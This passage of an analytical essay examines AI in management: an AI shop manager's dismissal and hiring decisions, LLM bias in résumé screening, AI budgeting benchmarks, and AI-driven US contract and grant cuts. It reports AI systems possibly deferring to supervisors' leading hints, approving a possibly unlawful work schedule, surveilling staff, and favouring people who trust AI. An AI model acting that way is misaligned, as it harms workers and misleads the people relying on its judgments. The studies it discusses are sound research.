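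The reports also conflict over earlier warnings. The Next Web and Ynetnews' *AI agent put in charge of human workers* describe months of escalating warnings and extra training, while The Star reports that Luna routinely forgave the lateness. Andon Labs had reported earlier that Luna and Mona, an agent running its café in Stockholm, had issued no warnings for 27 unexcused late arrivals. Some of these accounts may cover different periods, or the warnings may have come from human staff. If Luna did give the warnings, it had lost track of its own disciplinary record as well as its handbook. That would explain the mild first proposal, which TechFeed describes as a verbal caution and the other reports describe as a formal warning.

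It is also unclear how much Luna was exercising judgment and how much it was agreeing with its human supervisors. LobsterBlog, commenting on TIME's report, claims that Luna complied only after the human manager made clear that they wanted a dismissal. Asking whether someone is "really the right fit" is a leading question.

Andon Labs' later tests give a little evidence on this. It replayed the scenario three times on each of seven models. Four recommended dismissal every time, and one, GPT-5.6 Terra, never did. More capable models tended to choose dismissal more consistently. In a further test, GPT-4o, an older model that critics had called too eager to please users, chose dismissal in only 20% of runs. If the replays contained the same hints, a model that just gave its supervisors what they wanted should have chosen dismissal more often. The seven-model comparison had only three runs per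 model, so it can't support strong conclusions.

Luna's search for a replacement went no better. One applicant's record had several worrying features, including frequent job changes, which Luna treated as broad experience. In all 21 replays, the models recommended hiring the applicant. Once Andon Labs reminded them of the dismissed worker's conduct, they recommended checking references first in 18 of the 21. Luna could not reach any of the referees, but it arranged a paid trial shift and again recommended hiring. The applicant was not hired only because Andon Labs insisted on at least one reference.

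Luna had access to nearly everything it needed for these decisions, so the case offers little support for the argument about unwritten knowledge. It even approved a seven-day working week that may have broken California labour law, which is well documented. Its weakness was in applying available information at the right time without being told to. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, thinks a human boss would have fired the worker much sooner.

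Better engineering could probably fix much of this. Ordinary attendance software can count late arrivals and send an alert after the third, and an agent could run the same check every week. But the check would not reveal why the worker was late, which a decent human manager would have asked early on. Neither The Star nor The Next Web gives the reason. If it was a sick child or a cancelled bus route, a different shift might have been a better response than a warning.

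Human staff at the shop sometimes had the opposite problem: they knew the situation but had no authority. Two doctors who visited in June tried to buy something while Luna was offline, but the employee could not take their money because nobody had authorised it. The doctors exchanged emails with Luna for about two weeks, and the mugs they bought arrived broken.

### How models weigh an attitude to AI

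A model that has the right text in front of it can still give weight to the wrong parts. Mao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Nepotism in Organizational Governance*, tested whether models that screen job applicants favour people who trust AI. They started with 2,484 real résumés from 24 job categories and kept the 566 that had a self-introduction of suitable length and did not mention AI. A language model then rewrote each introduction in four ways, with instructions to keep the facts the same:

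- The trusting version expresses confidence in AI and supports using it more widely.
- The neutral version mentions using AI for tasks such as drafting, without saying whether the applicant trusts it.
- The sceptical version shows familiarity with AI but stresses checking its output and leaving decisions to humans.
- The generalist version does not mention AI and stresses communication and reliability.

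Seven models then chose between two versions of the same résumé. Each pair appeared in both orders, to cancel out any preference for whichever version came first. The result is a score:

score = 100 × (wins − losses) / number of comparisons

If there were no ties, a score of 80 means the model preferred the first version about 90% of the time. A negative score means it preferred the second more often.

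| Model | Trusting over neutral | Trusting over sceptical | Neutral over sceptical | Generalist over sceptical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 15 | 51 | 46 | 9 |
| GPT-4o | 37 | 81 | 79 | 13 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6 | 55 | 62 | 54 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | −34 | 56 | 81 | 58 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 3 | 42 | 16 | 6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −2 | 45 | 72 | 62 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 16 | 53 | 72 | 21 |

Every model preferred every other version to the sceptical one. Two of the models favoured the neutral version over the trusting one, so they did not consistently reward enthusiasm. They did reward neutral mentions of AI, with neutral résumés scoring between 9 and 81 against generalist ones. Some of this may be reasonable, because an employer might want people who know how to use AI. But it also happened in job categories such as chef and fitness, where the skill has little to do with the work.

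The penalty for sceptics is harder to defend, because they said they would check an AI's work, which most employers claim to want from staff who use it. The models' explanations often described the candidate chosen over the sceptic as more "efficient" or "strategic".

These scores measure how consistent a preference is, not how large. The two résumés differed only in one paragraph, so even a slight preference could decide nearly every comparison. When Mao and colleagues compared different candidates with each other, attitudes to AI mattered less than real differences in qualifications. The bias would therefore mainly affect close calls, which promotions often are. The models also answered without reasoning at length first. Newer models might do better, but in the table Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 penalised sceptics at least as heavily as the older Google and Anthropic models.

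Mao and colleagues then asked what might happen if such hiring filled a company's board with people who trust AI. They created 154 business proposals, some sound and some with a fatal flaw that a careful reader could find in the text, such as a breach of regulations or figures that did not add up. Boards of GPT-4o agents voted on the proposals. The members of each board shared the same attitude to AI, and all the boards received the same analysis from an AI adviser.

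Trusting boards approved 86.5% of the flawed proposals, neutral boards 77.0%, generalist boards 51.4% and sceptical boards 14.9%. Sceptical boards still approved 97.5% of the sound proposals, the same share as trusting boards. When flawed proposals would have transferred executive decisions to AI agents, trusting boards approved them 27.8 percentage points more often than ordinary flawed proposals, and neutral boards 36.4 points more often.

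The gap between 86.5% and 14.9% is large, but the researchers set the boards' attitudes through prompts. The sceptical prompt emphasised verification, so those agents predictably found more errors. The result shows that instructions can make GPT-4o much more or less careful. It is weak evidence about human directors, who may be enthusiastic about AI and still read a budget closely. The members of each simulated board also shared the same attitude, whereas a real board with a single stubborn sceptic might catch many of the flaws.

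### Trying to fix the bias with a prompt

Mao and colleagues propose a remedy for the hiring stage, Merit-Attitude Factorization, that needs no retraining. The usual prompt asks for one overall choice, so a candidate's attitude to AI can affect how the model judges everything else. Their prompt asks the model to score skills, impact and professionalism separately and to record the attitude to AI in a separate field. The final score is the average of those three scores, and evidence relevant to the job breaks ties. They compared this with a simpler instruction to ignore enthusiasm or scepticism about AI unless it showed a relevant skill. They tested both only on GPT-4o, and in the test results a score closer to zero is better.

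| Comparison | Usual prompt | Told to ignore attitudes | Separate scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting over neutral | 37 | −42 | −11 |
| Trusting over generalist | 81 | 4 | 14 |
| Neutral over generalist | 81 | 74 | 50 |
| Trusting over sceptical | 81 | 59 | 54 |
| Neutral over sceptical | 79 | 92 | 78 |
| Generalist over sceptical | 13 | 82 | 63 |

Separate scores greatly reduced the advantage of mentioning AI, but sceptics gained much less. Against candidates who never mentioned AI, sceptics did far worse than before, with the score rising from 13 to 63. Mao and colleagues suggest that a sentence about checking an AI's work both expresses an attitude and describes a skill. If the model treats the whole sentence as attitude, the candidate gets no credit for the skill. The generalist's remarks about communication and reliability don't carry this risk.

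The simpler instruction did even more harm in that comparison, and telling the model to act as an experienced human recruiter changed almost nothing. A model may not disregard something just because the prompt tells it to, so an employer has to test the prompt on its own cases and check the results for every group that the new wording might affect.

This matters for performance reviews as well as hiring, although the study did not test reviews. Much of the context that defenders want models to read can likewise be interpreted in two ways. An employee who writes "I don't think this is ready to launch" could be a pessimist or the only person who had checked. Colleagues usually know which, because they remember whether the employee's earlier warnings were right. A model might be able to reconstruct that history from the files, but someone would have to ask it to, as with Luna's handbook.

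### The cost of recording more

Employers have to record more about their workers if they want software to take more context into account. Many American firms already monitor their workers' conversations and messages. Using those records to rate people gives firms a reason to keep more records for longer.

An AI manager can watch staff closely and still misjudge which problems matter. Success reported that Luna reviewed security video, saw an employee looking at a phone during a slow hour and then updated the staff handbook. Someone in the empty shop might have thought nothing of it. Yet Luna overlooked most of a colleague's 17 late arrivals. OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026), an AI-generated entry in its incident database, lists the surveillance of employees as a privacy concern.

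Wide access also creates a risk of leaks. Banks have to keep some departments from learning what others know, for example about a client's planned takeover. Shen counts breaches of these barriers among the main risks of language models in finance. Personnel decisions need similar barriers. If a model has read an employee's request for medical leave, the request might influence a rating or appear in a summary for someone who should not know about it. The firm can restrict what the model reads, but this could exclude the medical leave, which may be the best explanation for a bad quarter.

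Experiments by Goergen and colleagues suggest that employees will also change what they write once they know it will be used to assess them. Staff who expect software to read their chats have reason to answer questions in public channels, thank each other often and make complaints by phone. In another example of Goodhart's law, each of these changes makes the written record a worse guide to how the team works.

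Given the bias that Mao and colleagues found, an accountant who distrusts an AI's figures and checks them could improve her chances by leaving that out of her self-assessment. If enough people did the same, the firm would find it harder to tell which staff were checking the AI's work.

Employers could limit the surveillance by letting employees choose which messages and documents the model sees. Ana could submit her chat log, and Ben could ask three colleagues to write a few lines about his help. The model would still have more than a ticket count to work from. But this approach favours people who are good at presenting themselves, so a manager who knows the team would still have to speak up for those who submit too little.

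## Can AI allocate budgets well?

Team heads write their own budget requests, so whoever divides a firm's money has to judge claims from people who gain by exaggerating. Employees exaggerate in self-assessments too, but their line manager sees their work most weeks. A finance director may speak to a team head only a few times a year.

AI could help with some parts of budgeting. It can read every request in full, compare each one with years of past spending, and recalculate the budget whenever a forecast changes. But good budgeting also depends on information that is hard to quantify, and most tests that put AI in charge of a company's money have gone badly.

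### Padded requests and year-end spending

In *Corporate budgeting is broken* (2001), the economist Michael Jensen argued that tying bonuses to budget targets encourages managers to lie, by setting their targets too low and inflating their results. Suppose a sales manager expects to sell 120 machines and gets a bonus for reaching her target. She could easily miss a target of 120, so she proposes 100. The firm then plans for 100 and orders too few parts. Jensen proposed separating bonuses from the budget entirely.

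In a longer version, Jensen (2003) wrote that the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, which came after his first draft, were consistent with his argument. That may be true, but famous frauds are poor evidence of how much an ordinary department exaggerates.

Departments have the opposite incentive when they request money: to exaggerate what they need. If a department needs 100 and expects finance to cut every request by 10%, it asks for 111. Finance notices the padding and cuts by 15% the next year, so the department asks for 118, while a newcomer who honestly asks for 100 gets 85.

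Departments also have a reason to spend whatever is left of their budgets in December. If next year's budget equals this year's spending, a department that saves 8 this year will have 8 less next year, so it buys laptops it doesn't need.

An AI system that learns from past budgets will treat the padding and the December laptops as real needs unless someone corrects it. But software is also well suited to finding such patterns. It can compare each department's requests with what the department later spent, and flag departments whose spending jumps every December. However, it can't determine from the ledger whether a December purchase was waste or a delivery that arrived late. If the firm penalises December spending, Goodhart's law suggests that departments will make the same purchases earlier in the year.

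### Why some knowledge stays with the team

*Information Production and Capital Allocation* (Stein, 2002) offers a theory of when head office should divide the money and when it should leave the choice to people closer to the work. It compares how well different kinds of firm gather information about investment projects and fund the best ones. In this theory, small firms with a single manager do best when the information is soft and the manager cannot credibly pass it on. Large hierarchies do best when people can "harden" information at no cost, turning it into something others can verify, and send it up the chain.

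For example, the manager of a small bank may know that a baker kept paying her suppliers through a bad winter, while head office sees only the bakery's accounts. If head office bases the loan decision on the accounts alone, the manager's knowledge doesn't help the baker, and the manager has little reason to get to know the next customer. Stein argues that autonomy matters most where a firm depends on people gathering this kind of knowledge.

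When large banks buy small ones, lending to small businesses falls sharply, which Stein says his model would predict, though the reason may just be that large banks prefer larger customers. In *Segment information production and the diversification discount*, Garrett tested the model on a broad sample of firms from 1985 to 2003. Firms that produced more soft information were less likely to have several divisions. Among firms that did have several divisions, investors placed a lower value on those that produced more soft information. But Garrett had to use spending on research and advertising as a proxy for soft information, and firms that spend heavily on these, such as drug companies and soft-drink makers, differ from firms such as steel mills in many other ways.

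If language models make it easy to turn soft information into hard information, Stein's theory becomes an argument for AI budgeting. A model could interview forty team heads, read their project notes and give head office a summary for each team. Under Stein's theory, this would favour central decisions over local ones.

This seems about half right. The theory requires information that others can believe, and writing something down doesn't make it believable. A model can record a team head's claim that a client will sign in March, but head office still can't check it. If every team head uses a chatbot to write the request, good writing is also no longer a sign that someone has thought the request through. A record of whose past forecasts came true would be more useful. Firms could keep such a record without AI, though few finance directors have time to do it for every team.

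### An invented example: two borrowed engineers

Teams also lend each other staff, often without telling anyone. The following invented example shows how a formula that seems sensible can turn such a loan into a permanent transfer.

Teams A and B have ten engineers each. B falls behind, so the head of A lends it two engineers for the year, and the head of B promises aloud to return them. Every engineer produces 5 units of work. A's remaining eight produce 40 and B's twelve produce 60. The firm then lets a system divide next year's 20 posts by output:

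posts for a team = 20 × team's output / total output

The formula gives A 20 × 40/100 = 8 posts and B 12, so the loan becomes permanent. The data contain no errors, but the formula only reproduces the existing staffing. All the engineers are equally productive, so the output figures are no reason to favor either team. If A lends two more people the following year, the split becomes 6 and 14.

After this, the head of A will refuse the next request, even if the loan would help the firm. If B's work is so urgent that each borrowed engineer is worth 9 units there instead of 5, lending two of them gains the firm 8 units in a year. But B's output is then 68 against A's 40, so the formula leaves A with only about 7.4 of its ten posts.

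An executive using a spreadsheet could make the same mistake, but the head of A would probably be in the meeting to object. The promise is a relational contract, and it is broken because the system that divides the posts has no information about it.

The firm can fix this case by recording the loan and crediting each engineer's work to their home team. Both teams then have an output of 50 and get ten posts. That works for a year-long loan of two people, but hardly anyone will record an afternoon spent helping another team. A language model could also ask about temporary staffing before it allocates posts. It should ask the heads of both teams, because the head of B has a reason not to mention the loan.

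### Simulated companies, from GPT-4o to EnterpriseArena

No one seems to have tested a language model on dividing a real firm's budget among rival departments. Researchers have mostly used simulated companies. In 2024 Hamza Mudassir, Kamal Munir and colleagues, a group linked to Cambridge's business school, described in *Harvard Business Review* a game in which players ran a car company. The 344 human players included students and executives from a South Asian bank. GPT-4o, then OpenAI's leading model, beat the best of them on most business measures, but the game's virtual board dismissed it sooner because it coped badly with sudden shocks such as a collapse in demand. Much stronger models have since replaced GPT-4o, so the result is mainly of historical interest, but later tests found a similar weakness.

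*Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?* (Han, Qian and colleagues, March 2026) introduces a longer test called EnterpriseArena. An AI agent acts as finance chief of a consumer lender with $15 million in cash and 5,000 borrowers, and tries to keep it in business for 132 months. The economy follows real data from 2015 to 2025, with the dates disguised so that a model can't identify the pandemic.

Each month the agent may request information up to 20 times and then take one action. It can close the books, which gives it accurate accounts, or try to raise money, or do nothing. If cash falls below zero, the run ends with a score of zero. Otherwise the result is:

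score = 5 × last year's revenue + cash − $5,000 × number of information requests

The agent has to raise money before it needs it, because requests can fail and successful ones take one to six months to pay out. Each successful sale of shares cuts the next one's chance of success by a quarter, and lenders refuse all requests once debt reaches about 1.17 times equity.

Only 16% of the runs survived all 132 months, and five of the eleven models had no surviving runs. The table shows six of the twelve players, with scores averaged over each player's runs.

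| Player | Runs that survived | Score ($ million) | Months spent closing the books | Months spent doing nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 100% | 152.2 | 94% | 2% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 80% | 78.8 | 28% | 58% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50% | 26.1 | 10% | 83% |
| GLM-5 | 20% | 29.2 | 10% | 82% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 20% | 16.0 | 0% | 95% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 0 | 1% | 99% |

Most failures came between months 40 and 60, when the economy weakened. By then the human experts had built up a large reserve, while most models had little more than they started with. GPT-5.4 identified in its first month that new lending was draining the company's cash. It then ran an optimistic forecast, dismissed the risk and took almost no further action. Qwen3.5-397B kept running forecasts but never closed the books, so it planned with poor information.

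Larger models did not reliably do better. Qwen3.5-9B, which is small enough to run on a good home computer, survived four runs, while a model from the same family more than forty times its size survived one. But most models had only five runs, so two equally good models could differ that much by luck. The result is a reason not to assume that larger models do better, but it is weaker evidence for choosing a small one.

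The human comparison is also limited, because it includes only two finance professionals, who each played once. Judging by the descriptions of their experience, they seem to be the same experts who had checked the simulator's accounts, which may have helped them.

For budgeting, the bigger limitation is that the simulated lender has no departments. The agent never chooses between two teams, receives an inflated budget request or negotiates with anyone. Han and colleagues acknowledge that a real finance chief works with a board and department heads. EnterpriseArena measures whether a model can keep a company solvent, which is necessary for setting budgets, but a model could pass it and still be easily misled by a sales director.

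### Newer models

Later models do better, though still unevenly. *CEO-Bench* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) gave 16 models a simulated software company with $1 million in cash and no customers. Each model ran the company three times, for 500 simulated days each time. This test is closer to budgeting because the model has to divide money among advertising, product development, customer support and research. It also has to work out from sales records which kind of advertising reaches each of up to 26 customer groups.

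| Player | Cash after the best run | Runs that went bankrupt |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule, no AI | $15.8 million | not reported |
| Claude Fable 5 | $12.6 million | 1 of 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $11.3 million | 2 of 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $2.4 million | 1 of 3 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | $0.4 million | 0 of 3 |

No other model finished with more than about $75,000. The best runs were still impressive. Claude Fable 5 wrote programs to forecast its cash under several assumptions about how many customers would leave, and it was still changing its plans near the end. It also directed 88% of its development spending at particular customer groups, compared with 11% for Grok 4.20, which went bankrupt in every run.

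The fixed rule that outperformed all the models keeps prices constant, concentrates on a few customer groups and buys computing capacity according to recent use. The comparison is a little unfair to the models, because Chen and colleagues tried many versions of the rule in the simulator and reported the best, whereas the models had no practice runs. A real firm can't rerun a year to find its best rule either. Still, a finance department should probably compare any AI budget with a simple rule before paying for it.

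The risk of bankruptcy is more worrying than AI's loss to a rule-based strategy. GPT-5.6 Sol did very well in one of its three runs but went bankrupt at around day 190 in the other two. An employer gets only one run, and neither the average result nor the best one shows this risk.

In December 2026, Andon Labs, the company behind the San Francisco shop, published a test in which three even newer models each started five real online businesses and tried to make money. Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, identifies the models as Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon, and reports that each business had $1,000 to spend. All 15 lost money, according to Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*. GPT-6.2 Astra lost the least, an average of $89 per business, but made no sales. Claude Fable 5.2 made 11 sales and lost an average of $203 per business.

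This result is weak evidence, because many sound businesses lose money in their first 77 hours, and over so short a period the model that spends least will tend to win. In EnterpriseArena, which lasts 11 simulated years, the same caution led to bankruptcy. A firm that tests AI budgeting systems over one quarter could likewise choose the one that cuts the most.

### Conflicting advice

Managers who set budgets also have to listen to people who disagree. *Can LLMs Be CEOs?* (Dai, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested this more directly by asking models to move money between the business units of seven invented companies. Before each decision, the model considers the views of four executives, each with private information and a typical bias. For instance, the finance chief worries about debt and the marketing chief wants growth. Fixed rules then score the plan on how well it balances the advice,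 suits the company's condition and takes account of earlier decisions.

In one case, a company has 8.2 months of cash left and a promising new unit. The marketing chief wants to move 20–25% of the budget to the unit, while the technology chief warns that it can absorb only about 6 percentage points more until it has better infrastructure. Claude 3.5 Haiku moved 21%, more or less as the marketing chief wanted, and scored 54 out of 100. GPT-OSS-20B moved 12%, planned to move the rest later, and scored 85.

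In another case, the firm had spent two rounds building up a unit whose market then shrank by 35%. Claude 3.5 Haiku moved only 3% away from the unit, like a manager who can't admit that a project has failed. The most common fault across all five models was moving too little money. Nearly all the plans stayed within the formal limits, so checking that the numbers add up would not have caught these problems.

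The test has only 13 scenarios, with one run each, and the models are small or old. It has no human players for comparison, and its designers judged what counts as bold enough. The advisers see things from their own department's perspective, but they have nothing at stake. They don't pad requests in response to last year's cuts, and the model can't learn from past dealings with them whose numbers to discount.

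A model may also budget well in one setting and badly in another. In one part of *AllocBench* (2026), a model watches coloured items appear one at a time and can spend a limited budget on keeping the colours it expects to see again. Four leading models handled this sensibly, and more than 70% of the time they waited for evidence that a colour was common. When they faced a similar choice about which software tools to write and save, the models mostly spent their budget on the task in front of them and considered the limit only when the budget had nearly run out. A model that does well on a textbook budgeting exercise may therefore not do as well with a finance department's own requests.

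### Contracts at the Department of Veterans Affairs

Governments have already used AI to help choose real cuts. In March 2025 the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs about 170 hospitals, was reviewing its contracts. Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer with no experience in health care or government, joined the review from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting body that Elon Musk then ran. By his second day, he had a first version of an AI tool that labelled contracts "MUNCHABLE", meaning that the VA could do without them.

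ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, obtained the code and published its findings in June 2025. The tool flagged more than 2,000 contracts. It gave the model only about the first 2,500 words of each contract, which contain little more than a summary. It also valued more than a thousand contracts at $34 million each, when some were worth as little as $35,000. The correct values were available in public databases.

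The instructions exempted "direct patient care" but did not explain how the VA works or which contracts the law requires. The model therefore flagged a core part of the VA's purchasing system and, as ProPublica found when it examined the prompts, internet service. A hospital can't treat patients for long without either, but an internet service contract need not mention patients in its opening pages.

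It is less clear how much damage the tool did. ProPublica found at least two dozen flagged contracts that the VA had cancelled, including one to maintain a gene-sequencing device used in cancer research. The VA said its experts and senior staff reviewed every decision several times. Lavingia said people checked the list before any cancellation and staff corrected the wrong values. The VA might have cancelled some of these contracts anyway, but outsiders can't easily tell because it never published a reliable list of cancellations. Democrats on a Senate committee later counted 655, dozens more than the VA had disclosed, according to ProPublica.

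Lavingia's defence was that nobody could have read 90,000 contracts (the VA put the number at 76,000) in the 30 days that a presidential order allowed. That is a fair argument for using software to decide which contracts people should read first, but it does little to justify the deadline, which also left little time to hear from people who knew what the contracts were for. Even before the tool existed, VA staff sometimes had only hours to defend a contract, and one internal email limited them to a single sentence of at most 255 characters, which is hardly enough to explain why a ward depends on an obscure supplier.

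### Humanities grants and the court ruling

In the second case, the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), a federal agency, terminated more than 1,400 grants to scholars and institutions in April 2025. In May 2026 Judge Colleen McMahon ruled the terminations unlawful and permanently blocked the government from enforcing them, as Bloomberg Government's *Mass Termination of Humanities Grants Deemed Unlawful, Enjoined* (2026) reports.

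The judge found that DOGE officials had controlled which grants were ended, although no law gave them that power. To find grants linked to subjects such as diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), they gave ChatGPT cursory descriptions and had it write reasons for counting the grants as DEI, according to SDNY Blog, a legal site that follows the court. This method flagged a grant for an anthology of short fiction by Jewish writers from the Soviet Union, PBS reported.

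The ruling does not forbid AI in budgeting. The government lost because it had discriminated against viewpoints, violated equal protection and acted without authority, all of which would have been illegal without AI too. *Federal Court Orders Reinstatement of More Than 1,400 NEH Grants*, a summary by the law firm Feldesman, quotes the court as calling ChatGPT the government's "chosen instrument" and holding that its use did not excuse unconstitutional conduct. A private company has more freedom over what it funds, but the same reasoning would make it hard for any employer to blame an unlawful cut on a chatbot.

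In both cases officials asked a model to sort spending into "keep" and "cancel" from a short description, without asking what would happen if the money stopped. Today's models are much better than the ones Lavingia used and would have made fewer errors with the sums, but they would still have struggled with those instructions, because a one-paragraph description of a grant doesn't contain the reviewers' reasons for funding it.

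### Are people more honest with a machine?

People who pad their budget requests to a finance director might pad them more, or less, when software decides. In *Honesty in the Digital Age* (2022), Alain Cohn, Tobias Gesche and Michel Maréchal paid people to toss coins in private and report the results, with favourable results earning more. Participants cheated significantly more when they reported to a machine than to a person, and giving the machine human features made no difference. Those who reported to a person were especially reluctant to claim an unlikely number of favourable tosses, which suggests that they cared about how they looked. When participants could choose between the two, the dishonest ones preferred the machine.

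This is a warning for firms that want to replace budget meetings with a form. In a meeting, a team head who asks for two unnecessary posts has to ask a colleague in person, and the colleague may remember it next year. But unlike a private coin toss, many budget claims can be checked. Finance can compare them with invoices, timesheets or last year's results, and software can check far more of them than a person can. Automation will probably reduce lies about things that leave a record, such as the price of a software licence, but it could easily increase lies about unrecorded things, such as how overworked a team is.

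Another approach is to design the process so that lying doesn't pay. *Resource Allocation and Conversion along the Org Chart* (2026) proposes a kind of internal market, in which units at each level of a company bring budgets and a program finds prices that balance their demands. In one example, a unit's demand is:

demand = the smaller of (budget / price) and the unit's own limit

The paper argues that misreporting isn't a concern here, since a department that understates its budget or its limit only weakens its claim. Department heads, however, are usually tempted to overstate. Suppose a department has a budget of 10, the price is 2 per unit and it needs 3 units. If it reports a limit of 5, it can get up to 5 units. It has no reason to ask for less unless it can use the leftover money for something else, so the firm would have to let departments keep their savings. Someone also has to set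 each department's starting budget, and department heads would lobby over that instead.

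## Does human review correct the machine's mistakes?

The Department of Veterans Affairs defended its contract cuts by saying that its experts had reviewed every decision. Employers that use AI for ratings and promotions usually offer the same assurance, and European law requires human oversight of some of these systems. But review helps only if people change the wrong recommendations and keep the correct ones.

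Managers can easily correct some of the software's mistakes. Korn Ferry's *Is AI Mucking Up Performance Reviews?* (2025), an article from a consulting firm, gives the example of an employee who misses a sales target because their employer moved them to a special assignment for three months. The software may register only the missed target. A manager who knows about the assignment can override its recommendation. However, researchers have found evidence that managers also override low ratings that employees deserved and approve wrong ones without thinking.

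### Why managers reject low ratings

Managers very often rate performance leniently. Studies have found that 60–70% of employees typically receive one of the top two ratings, according to UNSW BusinessThink. A manager who gives a low rating has to justify it to an unhappy employee and then keep working with that person.

Lenient managers aren't necessarily dishonest. Suppose a manager thinks an employee deserves about 3 out of 5 but isn't sure, and she minds rating someone too low twice as much as rating them too high. She does best to choose a rating that has a two-thirds chance of being high enough:

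chance that the rating is high enough = cost of rating too low / (cost of rating too low + cost of rating too high) = 2/3

If a manager's uncertainty follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5, she gives a rating of 3.2. If better information halves her uncertainty, she gives a 3.1. An accurate algorithm could therefore reduce leniency if managers use it.

In *Tough Ratings, Tougher Sell*, published in The Accounting Review, Fangbin Lin, Mandy Cheng and Kerry Humphreys studied how managers use an algorithm's ratings. According to UNSW BusinessThink, 242 experienced managers evaluated a hypothetical employee and could use an algorithm that produced a customer relationship score. The researchers randomly decided whether the algorithm recommended a high or a low rating, and they also varied how much control the managers had. One group could only accept or ignore the algorithm's rating.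 A second could change the final score (output adjustment). A third could change how the algorithm computed the score, by changing the weights on different parts of the customer feedback (process adjustment).

About 60% of managers used the algorithm when it gave a high rating, but about 42% did when it gave a low one. Lin and colleagues attribute the difference to managers' concern about damaging their relationship with the employee. They gave the same explanation in *Using Algorithms to be Lenient*, an earlier conference version of the study.

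In this experiment, managers who could change the final score (output adjustment) were no more likely to use a low rating than managers who could change nothing. This differs from other settings, such as sales forecasting, where people are more willing to use an algorithm if they can change its answer a little. Process adjustment raised the use of low ratings to 63%, about the same as for high ratings. It had no effect on managers who saw a high rating, presumably because they had no reason to question it.

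The managers' feeling that they understood how the algorithm reached its rating explained the increase, while their sense of autonomy and the time they spent trying out the algorithm did not.

### Using the algorithm is not the same as being right

The experiment measured whether managers used the algorithm, but not whether their ratings were accurate, because the employee was hypothetical and there was no real work to compare the ratings with. The 58% who rejected the low rating may have judged better or worse than the 42% who used it.

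Managers' general experience might explain the gap, but private knowledge of the employee can't, because the researchers assigned the ratings at random and no manager had met the person. Managers know that customers give bad scores for reasons an employee can't control, such as a price rise. They also know that a wrong low rating can lead to someone losing their job, while a wrong high one may cost the firm only a bonus, so it is reasonable to want more evidence before accepting a low rating. The evidence that concern for the relationship motivated managers is a statistical association, and managers who had that concern may also have worried about being unfair.

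In a real review, both explanations would probably be stronger, because the manager would have information about the employee that the software lacks and an actual relationship to protect.

The result for process adjustment should also be read with some caution. If the groups were equal in size, each had about 40 managers, so the rise from 42% to 63% represents about eight people. Managers can also change the weights to be lenient and still truthfully say that they used the algorithm. Suppose customers give a technician 2 for speed and 4 for courtesy. With equal weights, her score is 3. A manager who puts 80% of the weight on courtesy raises it to 3.6.

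If every manager chooses different weights for each employee, the firm also loses the common standard it bought the software for. Managers could instead agree on the weights for a job before they see anyone's results, then apply them to the whole team. That would keep most of the benefit of understanding the calculation, but nobody seems to have tested whether managers would still accept the low ratings.

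Managers can also feel that they understand an algorithm when they don't. *Explained, yet misunderstood* (2025), an experiment with 410 HR managers in Germany, added explanations to a recruiting dashboard and measured perceived and actual understanding separately. An employer that adopts process adjustment should also measure them separately, for instance by asking managers to predict how a score will change before they change a weight.

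### Recruiters who overruled a hiring test

Better evidence on whether overrides are right comes from hiring. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) studied 15 firms that employed people in simple service jobs, similar to data entry or call-centre work. The median worker left after 99 days, the first several weeks of which were paid training, so the firms wanted people who would stay longer. The firms introduced an online test that labelled applicants green, yellow or red. Recruiters saw the colour but could hire whomever they preferred.

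Workers hired with the test stayed about 25% longer than those hired without it. Hoffman and colleagues then looked at exceptions, cases in which a recruiter hired someone while an applicant with a better colour went unhired:

exception rate = exceptions made / largest number of exceptions possible

Suppose a recruiter has five green and five yellow applicants for two jobs and hires one of each. She has chosen the yellow applicant over four unhired greens, which counts as four exceptions. The maximum is ten, which she would have reached by hiring two yellows, each over five greens. Her exception rate is therefore 40%. The average in the study was 22%.

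A recruiter may make many exceptions because she notices things that the test misses, or because she is biased or mistaken. In data from 445 recruiters, when a recruiter's exception rate was one standard deviation higher, her hires stayed in the job for 6–7% less time. This suggests that recruiters didn't make exceptions only when they knew better, because then those who made more exceptions should have made better hires. The test also helped much less at sites that made many exceptions.

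To check whether these recruiters just had weak green applicants that month, Hoffman and colleagues looked at applicants whom a recruiter passed over and then hired in a later month. Greens passed over for a red stayed about 14% longer than the red did, and yellows passed over for a red stayed about 12% longer. Greens passed over for a yellow stayed about 4% longer, but this estimate is too imprecise to mean much. The recruiters also did not seem to be accepting shorter stays in exchange for higher productivity. In the six firms with data on output per hour, making exceptions did not bring in noticeably more productive workers.

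The main weakness is that the data include hires but not job offers. If every green applicant turned down the job, a recruiter who then hired a yellow applicant would appear to have ignored the test. The results also held in applicant pools with at least as many green applicants as vacancies, which makes this explanation less likely.

How far this applies to performance reviews is less clear. The recruiters judged strangers from a CV and an interview, and generally did not supervise them afterwards, so they had little chance to learn from their mistakes, whereas a manager has watched an employee work for a year. Hoffman and colleagues say that managers' knowledge may be more useful in skilled and complex jobs, and they cite research in which managers' discretion over performance management was valuable in a skilled service profession. The study is strong evidence against trusting overrides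 in simple jobs with a good test, but weaker evidence against letting a head engineer correct an AI's rating of her own team.

### Knowing something but weighing it badly

Even a manager with useful private information has to decide how far to depart from the recommendation. In *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong asked people to predict demand for 20 products while they could see an algorithm's predictions. They found that people tend to average the two, with much the same weight each time:

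final answer = w × own judgement + (1 − w) × algorithm's answer

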